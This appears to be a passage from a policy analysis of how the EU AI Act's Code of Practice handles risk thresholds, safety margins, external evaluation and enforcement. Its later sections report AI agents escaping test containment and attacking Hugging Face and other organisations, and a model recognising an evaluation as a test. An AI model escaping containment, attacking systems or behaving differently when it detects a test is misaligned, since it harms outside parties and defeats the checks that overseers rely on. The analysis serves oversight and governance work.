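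The best argument for capability thresholds is that testers can measure capabilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate risks. To check a capability threshold, testers need a realistic network and good elicitation. To check a risk threshold, analysts also have to estimate how many criminals will use the model, how often they will succeed, and how much damage they will do. The knowledge they need is split between providers, who know their models, and governments, which hold intelligence about attackers and weak points in society. In the cyber study described earlier, human and simulated experts could differ by more than a factor of ten on the increase in total risk. With that much disagreement, a limit of EUR 15 million would often fall inside the range of estimates, so analysts could not tell whether the model exceeded it.

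The best argument for risk thresholds is that they limit harm directly. The same capability can be nearly harmless when defences are strong and disastrous when they are weak, and a capability threshold does not reflect this difference. Risk thresholds can also use the same unit for different dangers. A provider that sets separate capability thresholds for cyber and biological risks might unknowingly accept a hundred times more expected deaths from one than from the other. Koessler and colleagues add that companies have tended to consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm but not how likely that harm is, which can make capability thresholds too strict.

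A provider can game a risk estimate by choosing optimistic assumptions, or a capability test by making too little effort to bring out the capability. For risk estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, because an assessor who sees only one step finds it harder to steer the total towards a desired result.

They recommend using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. The company first decides how much risk is acceptable, then uses risk models to find the capability at which the risk would exceed that level, and bases its decisions mainly on that capability threshold. US nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide which requirements a power plant must meet.

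In the invented extortion example, the baseline is EUR 20 million of damage a year, and the acceptable increase is EUR 15 million. The table gives assumed effects for models that can reliably solve hacking tasks at three levels of difficulty. The last column applies if safeguards keep half of the criminal groups from using the model.

| Hardest tasks the model solves | Attempts per group | Probability of last step | Increase without safeguards | Increase with safeguards |
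|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 4 | 0.3 | EUR 4 million | EUR 2 million |
| Level 2 | 5 | 0.4 | EUR 20 million | EUR 10 million |
| Level 3 | 6 | 0.5 | EUR 40 million | EUR 20 million |

Without a safety margin, the provider could release a level 1 model without these safeguards and a level 2 model only with them. A level 3 model would need better safeguards. The provider can decide by testing which tasks a model solves, but it has to recalculate the tiers when real-world conditions change. If the number of criminal groups doubled, a level 2 model with the same safeguards would add EUR 20 million and exceed the limit.

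Koessler and colleagues do not want risk thresholds to automatically determine whether a risk is acceptable while estimates remain so unreliable. Crossing a threshold could instead oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on their work, describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in companies' safety frameworks. It adds that a risk threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. A ban on "significantly" increasing risk would not be specific enough, because evaluators could agree on every estimate and still disagree about what counts as significant.

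The Code takes a similar approach, requiring every tier to include capabilities but making risk estimates optional. (Anderljung was also one of the Code's vice-chairs.) This is sensible given the poor quality of today's estimates. However, a provider can choose a capability tier without stating how much harm it considers acceptable, although it must still justify the tier.

### Who chooses the acceptable level?

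Two providers could both define measurable tiers but still tolerate very different risks. Provider A might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, while provider B might accept only a 1 in a million chance. On average, that is one death a year for A and one every thousand years for B. A would accept ten times the probability that the UK authority treats as unacceptable for dangerous transport, but the Code has no figure that rules this out.

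The main objection to this freedom is that providers earn money from releasing models, while other people bear much of the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. The *Pfizer* judgment supports this view, since it leaves the level of acceptable risk to a public authority with democratic responsibility.

Providers also decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that nobody obliges them to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. The criticism is partly overstated for signatories, who must explain in the Model Report why they decided to proceed and keep records of key decisions for the AI Office. It is stronger for disclosure to the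 public, which sees summaries at most. A taxonomy would make providers easier to compare, but they would still choose the acceptable level of risk themselves.

There are good arguments for the Code's approach. Providers know more than the Commission about what their models can do, and a numerical limit set in 2025 might have been badly wrong a year later. Providers that can choose their own safeguards also have a reason to look for cheaper and better ones. An official limit would not remove the need for judgement, since the AI Office would still have to check case by case whether each provider's estimate was sound. The provider's own view is also not final, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

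These arguments are convincing for methods and safeguards but weaker for the acceptable level of risk. Knowing a model well doesn't qualify a company to decide how many deaths a society should risk. The Commission could set a risk limit for a few kinds of catastrophe, such as attacks that kill more than 1,000 people, and leave the methods to providers. At first, exceeding the limit could lead to outside review instead of an automatic ban. This would allow for poor estimates without leaving the value judgement to the company.

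### A worked safety margin

A provider has to act before a test shows that a model has reached the limit, because the test may be wrong and the model may improve afterwards. Measure 4.1 therefore requires a safety margin that allows for changes in the sources of risk, errors in the assessment and safeguards that fail. The Code gives examples of each but no formula for the size of the margin.

The following illustrative calculation measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of a skilled person's work, and assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable at 100 hours. It also assumes that capability doubles every 4 months, that the provider reassesses after 6 months, and that the provider's tests may understate capability by a factor of 1.5.

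Capability that doubles every 4 months grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in 6 months. Multiplying by 1.5 for the testing error gives about 4.2. The provider should therefore act when a test shows 100 / 4.2, or about 24 hours, roughly a quarter of the limit. If a test shows 20 hours, the true figure could be 30 and grow to 85 by the next assessment, which is still under the 100-hour limit, but if it shows 30 hours, the true figure could be 45 and grow to 127.

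The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Doubling time | Time to reassessment | Possible understatement | Alarm level, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 1.5 times | 24% |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1.5 times | 40% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 1.5 times | 17% |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 times | 12% |

Most of the margin in the first row covers growth the provider already expects, and only the factor of 1.5 covers error. If capability doubles every 3 months instead of 4, a model that starts at the alarm level could reach about 141 hours before the next assessment. The provider should therefore calculate with the fastest plausible growth. It can set a higher alarm level if it tests more often. The 6-month interval matches the Code, under which providers must update the Model Reports of their most capable models at least every 6 months, with exceptions, for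 instance when a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed.

The growth rate also has to fit what the provider is assessing. A rate taken from successive generations of models may be too high for one released model, which improves only through updates, better tools and more computing time. The calculation requires a scale on which doubling is meaningful. If the limit is solving 80% of a benchmark, a quarter of that limit is 20%, but a model that solves 20% of the tasks may be much more or much less than two doublings away from the limit.

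The example leaves out safeguard failures, which can matter as much as the other two factors. If a provider believes its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests but they stop only 95%, five times as many get through as it expects. Toxicologists have used their safety factor for decades, whereas a factor of four for AI models is only as reliable as the few recent estimates it is based on.

### Forecasting the next tier

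New safeguards take time to build, so providers need to know in advance when they will need them. Under Measure 1.1, signatories must estimate, for each risk with defined tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution, and signatories must state their reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

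If a provider's best model can complete 25-hour tasks and the next tier starts at 100 hours, the model is two doublings away from that tier. At one doubling every 4 months, it would get there in 8 months. If the doubling time could be 3 to 6 months, the forecast is 6 to 12 months. If the tests understate capability by a factor of 1.5, the model can already complete 37.5-hour tasks, and the central estimate falls to less than 6 months. If the safeguards for the next tier take 9 months to build, the provider should already have started building them.

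The Code also allows signatories to use forecasts they produce together. In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code, considered how to do this. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, participants discussed combining companies' estimates into an industry view that they could update regularly. Research organisations presented possible approaches, which are to be refined further.

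Pooling can cancel out individual errors, and it gives a small provider better information than it could collect alone. It doesn't correct errors that everyone shares, such as a belief that the present trend will continue. How companies combine the numbers also matters. Suppose three providers put their chances of reaching a tier within six months at 20%, 30% and 40%. The average is 30%, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one provider reaches the tier is 66% (1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). Governments preparing hospitals or power grids need the 66% figure, because the danger begins with the first such model. The true probability is probably somewhat lower, because a new training method can spread quickly and so the chances aren't independent.

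### When competitors' models count

Some frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a provider relax its safeguards or go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor already offers a comparable model that may be unsafe. The limit then applies to the risk a release adds beyond that of models already on the market, so the choice of baseline, discussed earlier, becomes part of the acceptance decision.

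The argument for such clauses is that safeguards achieve little if criminals can easily go elsewhere. The safeguards still cost money and block some legitimate requests, such as those from engineers testing their own networks. Digital Magazin, a German trade publication, adds that a provider can hardly keep to stricter standards alone without losing market share. If its customers move to a less careful competitor, its caution may not reduce the total risk.

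Samwald and colleagues use similar reasoning in Commitment 6, which exempts a model from the Code's security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The argument is strong there because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. It is less convincing if the stolen model is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

The main objection, raised earlier against moving baselines, is that each step can look small while the total grows. Under the EUR 15 million limit used above, five successive releases could each add EUR 10 million of expected damage and stay within the limit, but together they would add EUR 50 million. Koessler and colleagues also warn against counting competitors' unreleased models. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

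A second unsafe model can add risk even if it is no more capable than the first. If each of two models complies with half of all dangerous requests, and their failures are independent, an attacker who tries both succeeds 75% of the time instead of 50%. A provider that wants to rely on a marginal-risk clause should therefore also limit the total increase in risk since a fixed date, and stop relying on the clause when the market as a whole reaches that limit.

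The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Office stressed that providers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin, which dates the Office's report on the meeting to 3 August, adds that a provider must document which competing model it is using as a comparison and which checks it will still carry out, and that the Office can reject the evidence. CADE mentions neither requirement in its two short accounts, so it is unclear whether they come from the Office. Digital Magazin also reports that the Office has not yet settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

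"Exceptional" has to mean more than that an unsafe competitor exists, because a fast-moving market may always have one. Measure 4.2 contains no exception for competition, so a provider can use a marginal-risk clause only as part of the acceptance criteria that it describes and justifies in its Framework. If the provider adds the clause after a competitor's release, it must record how and why it changed the Framework, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

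## Who makes and checks the assessments, and what do the first ones show?

A provider chooses the tests for its own model, estimates the risk and decides how much risk is acceptable. It also earns money from the release and needs no authority's approval beforehand. In food safety, independent experts assess the risk and public authorities decide what to do about it. A company that wants to sell a new food additive or pesticide in the EU also pays for most of the studies itself, but EFSA then judges them. Since 2021, companies have also had to notify EFSA when they commission such studies, so they can't drop one with an unwelcome result without EFSA knowing it existed.

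### Why providers assess their own models

Providers can test a model long before anyone else. Their staff can examine a half-trained version, switch off its safeguards, and ask the engineers who built it about an odd result. An outside team may have only a few weeks before release. Expertise is also scarce. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says that advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes a lot of talent and time. If an authority had to approve every update, it would delay repairs to a dangerous model as well as new releases.

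The first argument against self-assessment is commercial pressure. Virkkunen warned that competition is now so tough that companies may release products they have not tested enough. According to cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

A conflict of interest can distort an assessment even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a provider could score a test in four equally defensible ways, each with an independent 30% chance of making a dangerous model look acceptable. If the provider commits to one method in advance, it clears a dangerous model 30% of the time. If it tries all four and reports the most favourable result, that rises to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). A team close to a launch date can end up doing this unintentionally by double-checking only the bad results.

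Access, expertise and speed are good reasons for the provider to run most of the tests, but its conclusion should still be checked. A register like EFSA's would help. If providers had to tell the AI Office about each evaluation before running it, the Office could ask about any that were missing from the Model Report.

### Four responsibilities inside the company

The first check is internal. Commitment 8 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to define four responsibilities for systemic risk and assign them across the organisation:

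- Oversight: a committee of the board, for example, supervises how the company assesses and mitigates the risks.
- Ownership: executives manage the risks and the response to serious incidents, and can delegate the daily work.
- Support and monitoring: an executive such as a chief risk officer helps the risk owners and keeps watch on them. This person should not also run the activities that create the risk, such as research and development.
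- Assurance: an internal auditor, with outside help where appropriate, tells the board whether the whole process works.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment by its wording, context and purpose, and compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. The study focuses on the division of responsibilities, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for providers.

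Commitment 8 also requires providers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Information matters because warning signs may not reach the people in charge, as happened at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. A chief risk officer who doesn't receive those signs could miss the danger despite having every formal power.

The last part of the commitment concerns risk culture. Signs of a healthy one include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and staff who feel able to challenge decisions. Both are much harder for an outsider to check than an organisation chart. The people who hold the four responsibilities usually work for the company or sit on its board, so they have an interest in its success.

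Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code, while Meta has not signed. If its models qualify, Meta still has the legal duties in Article 55, but it can organise its internal checks differently provided it shows the Commission that its approach is adequate.

### External evaluators and their independence

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a signatory must have adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own evaluations. There are two exemptions.

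The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable. The provider must not foresee any materially different risk scenarios for the new model. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A model that sets new records will normally fail the benchmark condition, so the exemption mainly helps providers of less capable models.

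The second exemption applies if the provider looks for qualified evaluators early enough and finds none. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. Most evaluations also need about 20 business days, so a provider should allow at least eight weeks for both. If it finds nobody, it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The risk could still be acceptable if the safety margin is wide, but a provider already close to its limit might have to delay the release.

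The value of an outside evaluation depends on how much it differs from the provider's own. Suppose the provider's team misses a dangerous capability 20% of the time and an outside team misses it 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). If the outside team relies on the same prompts, tools and software, the two may fail on the same models, and the figure could rise to 20%, the same as if the provider's team had worked alone.

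The AI Office is working on a way to score evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes an online workshop on 15 July with experts from 19 organisations. The Office presented criteria for qualifications and independence, and participants suggested clarifying points such as how to score financial and management independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the subject and in evaluation, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office says the report reflects its current view, which may change as the field develops.

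Financial independence is difficult because the provider usually chooses the evaluator and often pays it. An evaluator that earns EUR 3 million of its EUR 5 million yearly revenue from one provider would find it hard to publish a damaging result, even if nobody at the provider tried to influence it. A limit on the share of revenue from any one client would help, though it could exclude small specialist firms with few clients.

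Evaluators also need good security. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* traces this to a misconfiguration at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, that gave the model real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. Hiring an outside firm to check for risks had therefore created a new one. The Code requires evaluators to have appropriate information security, but a firm that runs cyber tests must also be able to contain the model.

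A newer approach, called "embedded evaluation", gives independent evaluators much more access. Over an extended period, they work with a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents, much as an employee would. They can see problems that a short test of a finished model misses, such as an incident during training. The AI Office plans a workshop on this approach in January 2027. In its *Call for participants* for the workshop, the European Commission asks what embedded evaluators should be able to publish, and on what grounds a provider could delay or redact their findings.

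Closer access can weaken independence, because evaluators who spend months in a company's offices get to know its staff and may hope to be invited back. The invitation mentions cooling-off periods and rotation of individual evaluators as possible safeguards. Providers can also limit an investigation, as OpenAI did with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Before the work starts, when neither side knows what the findings will be, an embedded evaluator and the provider should agree on the period under review and the provider's right to redact.

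### The Scientific Panel

On 1 June 2026, the European Commission announced the 60 independent experts it had appointed to the Scientific Panel that advises it (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. Most work at universities, according to the Commission, and no country has more than three nationals on the panel. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

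The European Commission's call for applications required candidates for the scientific panel to have a doctorate or equivalent experience and to be independent of any AI provider. The implementing regulation on the panel (available on EUR-Lex) calls for public declarations of interest. Before the call opened, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had asked for careful scrutiny. ICCL argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies had invested heavily in academia to influence regulators indirectly. If an expert declares a research grant from a provider, the Commission still has to judge how much the grant matters.

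Some panel members also helped design the rules and methods. Bengio and Samwald helped draft the Code, Anderljung was one of its vice-chairs, and Hobbhahn and Wisakanto developed methods described in earlier sections. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, and these members know the methods' weaknesses better than most. But some of them may advise the AI Office on whether their own ideas work.

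The panel's main formal power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that an alert needs a simple majority and must include reasons and relevant facts. The Commission can then request documents, evaluate the model, ask for safeguards, or classify it as a model with systemic risk. If a third of its members (20 people) agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The panel can't compel a provider to answer, so it depends on the Commission for access.

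The panel has already helped with enforcement. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It met again on 23 November to plan work on evaluations and on the Code's four fixed risks.

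### When the Commission tests a model itself

Article 92 of the Act comes closest to EFSA's independent assessments. It allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the Board, which represents the member states. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Office can do this to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information the Office requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after a qualified alert from the panel.

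The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to evaluate a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. The provider therefore can't choose the evaluator or the test. The Commission's testers would still face the same difficulties as providers, such as bringing out a model's full capability and noticing when it recognises a test.

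The Commission has begun building the capacity to use this power. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its staff spot signs that models might evade human oversight. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was working on its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

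Staff numbers may limit how many models the Commission can examine in depth. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. That is about four people for each of the roughly ten leading providers, if they do no other work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With so few staff, the AI Office has to rely on providers' own assessments for most models and save its own evaluations for cases where something looks wrong.

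It also needs ways to find those cases. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has set up a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models. An employee who knows that the provider left a bad result out of its Model Report could tell the Office, which could not learn of the omission from the report alone.

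### What the public can read

The AI Office receives much more information than the public does. Signatories send it their Frameworks, Model Reports and reports on serious incidents. Each Model Report includes any available reports from external evaluators, or the reasons there were none.

The Code requires providers to publish only summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must give a high-level description of the assessment results and the safeguards. Providers can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

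Many providers also publish longer documents, often called system cards, when they release a model. Readers of either kind of document have to work out what the provider is claiming, because some common expressions are vague. A provider can truthfully say of any model that "we cannot rule out" a harm, since nobody can prove that a product will never cause harm, as the court accepted in *Pfizer*. The phrase covers a probability of one in ten as well as one in ten million. The word "low" sounds more definite but is just as hard to check without a range.

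"Cannot rule out" can still be useful when it refers to a risk tier. If a provider writes that it can't rule out that a model has reached a tier, and therefore applies that tier's safeguards, it is taking a sensible precaution before the evidence is complete. But the statement isn't an estimate of risk, because a tier mainly describes what the model can do.

The table compares an invented summary with a version that outsiders could check. The invented summary reads, "We cannot rule out that the model could help a novice carry out a biological attack. With our safeguards in place, we consider the risk low."

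| Element | Invented summary | Version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A novice carries out a biological attack | A person without laboratory training causes an outbreak in the EU within a year of release |
| Probability | "Cannot rule out"; "low" | The model adds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severity | Missing | Between 100 and 10,000 deaths |
| Uncertainty | Missing | The range allows for attackers who use better tools than the testers did |
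| Safety margin | Missing | The provider adds safeguards at a quarter of the capability it considers unacceptable |
| Outside review | Missing | Two named evaluators tested the model without safeguards for 20 business days |

The ranges in the right-hand column give an expected loss of between 0.001 and 10 deaths in the year. The upper figure is 10,000 times the lower, and a provider could describe any value in between as "low". Such a wide range is useful to the AI Office, even if it looks embarrassing, because it shows that the estimate can't support a close decision.

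The documents from Reflection's 2026 trial of its Beam model, which helped the company prepare for a release, can be compared with most of this list. So can the 2026 reports that OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face wrote after the attack.

| Element | Reflection's trial of Beam | Reports on the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A novice plans the reconstruction of a dangerous virus | Agents leave a test and attack another company |
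| Probability | A comparison with an existing model, which is not the probability of an attack | A single event, which is not a rate |
| Severity | Beyond the scope of a planning exercise | Access to some internal datasets and credentials |
| Uncertainty | A small trial without a statistically significant result or a laboratory test | A limited period of review, unreliable AI tools and some falsified records |
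| Safety margin | The result is too uncertain to establish one | The isolation failed, so it can't count towards one |

In both cases the scenario is clear and the uncertainty is visible, but the probability of harm is missing. The provider would need a risk model to estimate it.

The reports on the attack also benefited from outside review, because readers could compare OpenAI's account with a separate one from METR. However, METR had not checked OpenAI's account.

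Providers can help readers by publishing findings that weaken their own conclusions. For example, Anthropic reported signs that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised one of its evaluations as a test, which gives readers reason to be more cautious about the model's good behaviour in that evaluation.

### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it sent AI companies formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The later date can't be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. The error may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

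The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies about safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that the Commission did not name them. In October, Virkkunen said the safety questions had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms.

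The safety questions covered security, the use of external evaluators, and monitoring after release. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how an external evaluation should work, so they could see what standard the AI Office had in mind before it judged their answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided some documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that all the companies had answered the August requests by 9 November and that the Office was analysing the replies.

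### Questions about loss of control

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions to October, but Virkkunen herself gave journalists the November date.) The Commission asked about all instances in which models had breached containment, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and in their safety and security practices.

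Officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before these became public. But Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, which limits what they can report.

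The question about changed risk assessments is the most useful one for judging whether a provider's method is scientific, because a sound estimate has to respond to new evidence. Suppose a provider thinks its test environment is 90% likely to be secure, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a model escaping each year, and 10% likely to be weak, with a 1 in 5 chance. Its overall estimate is about 2% a year. If a model then escapes within the year, the probability that the environment is weak rises to about 96%, and the estimate for the next year rises to about 19% unless the provider makes changes. A provider that still reported 2% would have to show that its repairs had brought the risk back down to that level.

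Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this excludes the tests. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

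The text gives both sides some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But Article 55 applies to providers of models with systemic risk, and a provider is someone who places a model on the market. The Commission's case is therefore easier to make for a model that the company already sells or plans to sell. It is harder to make for the internal research model to which OpenAI attributes most of the attack, because the company never intended to release it. If the exclusion covers such models completely, a company could keep its most dangerous model for internal use without having to give the AI Office an assessment of it.

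KultureGeek reports that the two companies' replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January at the latest. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet announced any formal proceedings or fines.
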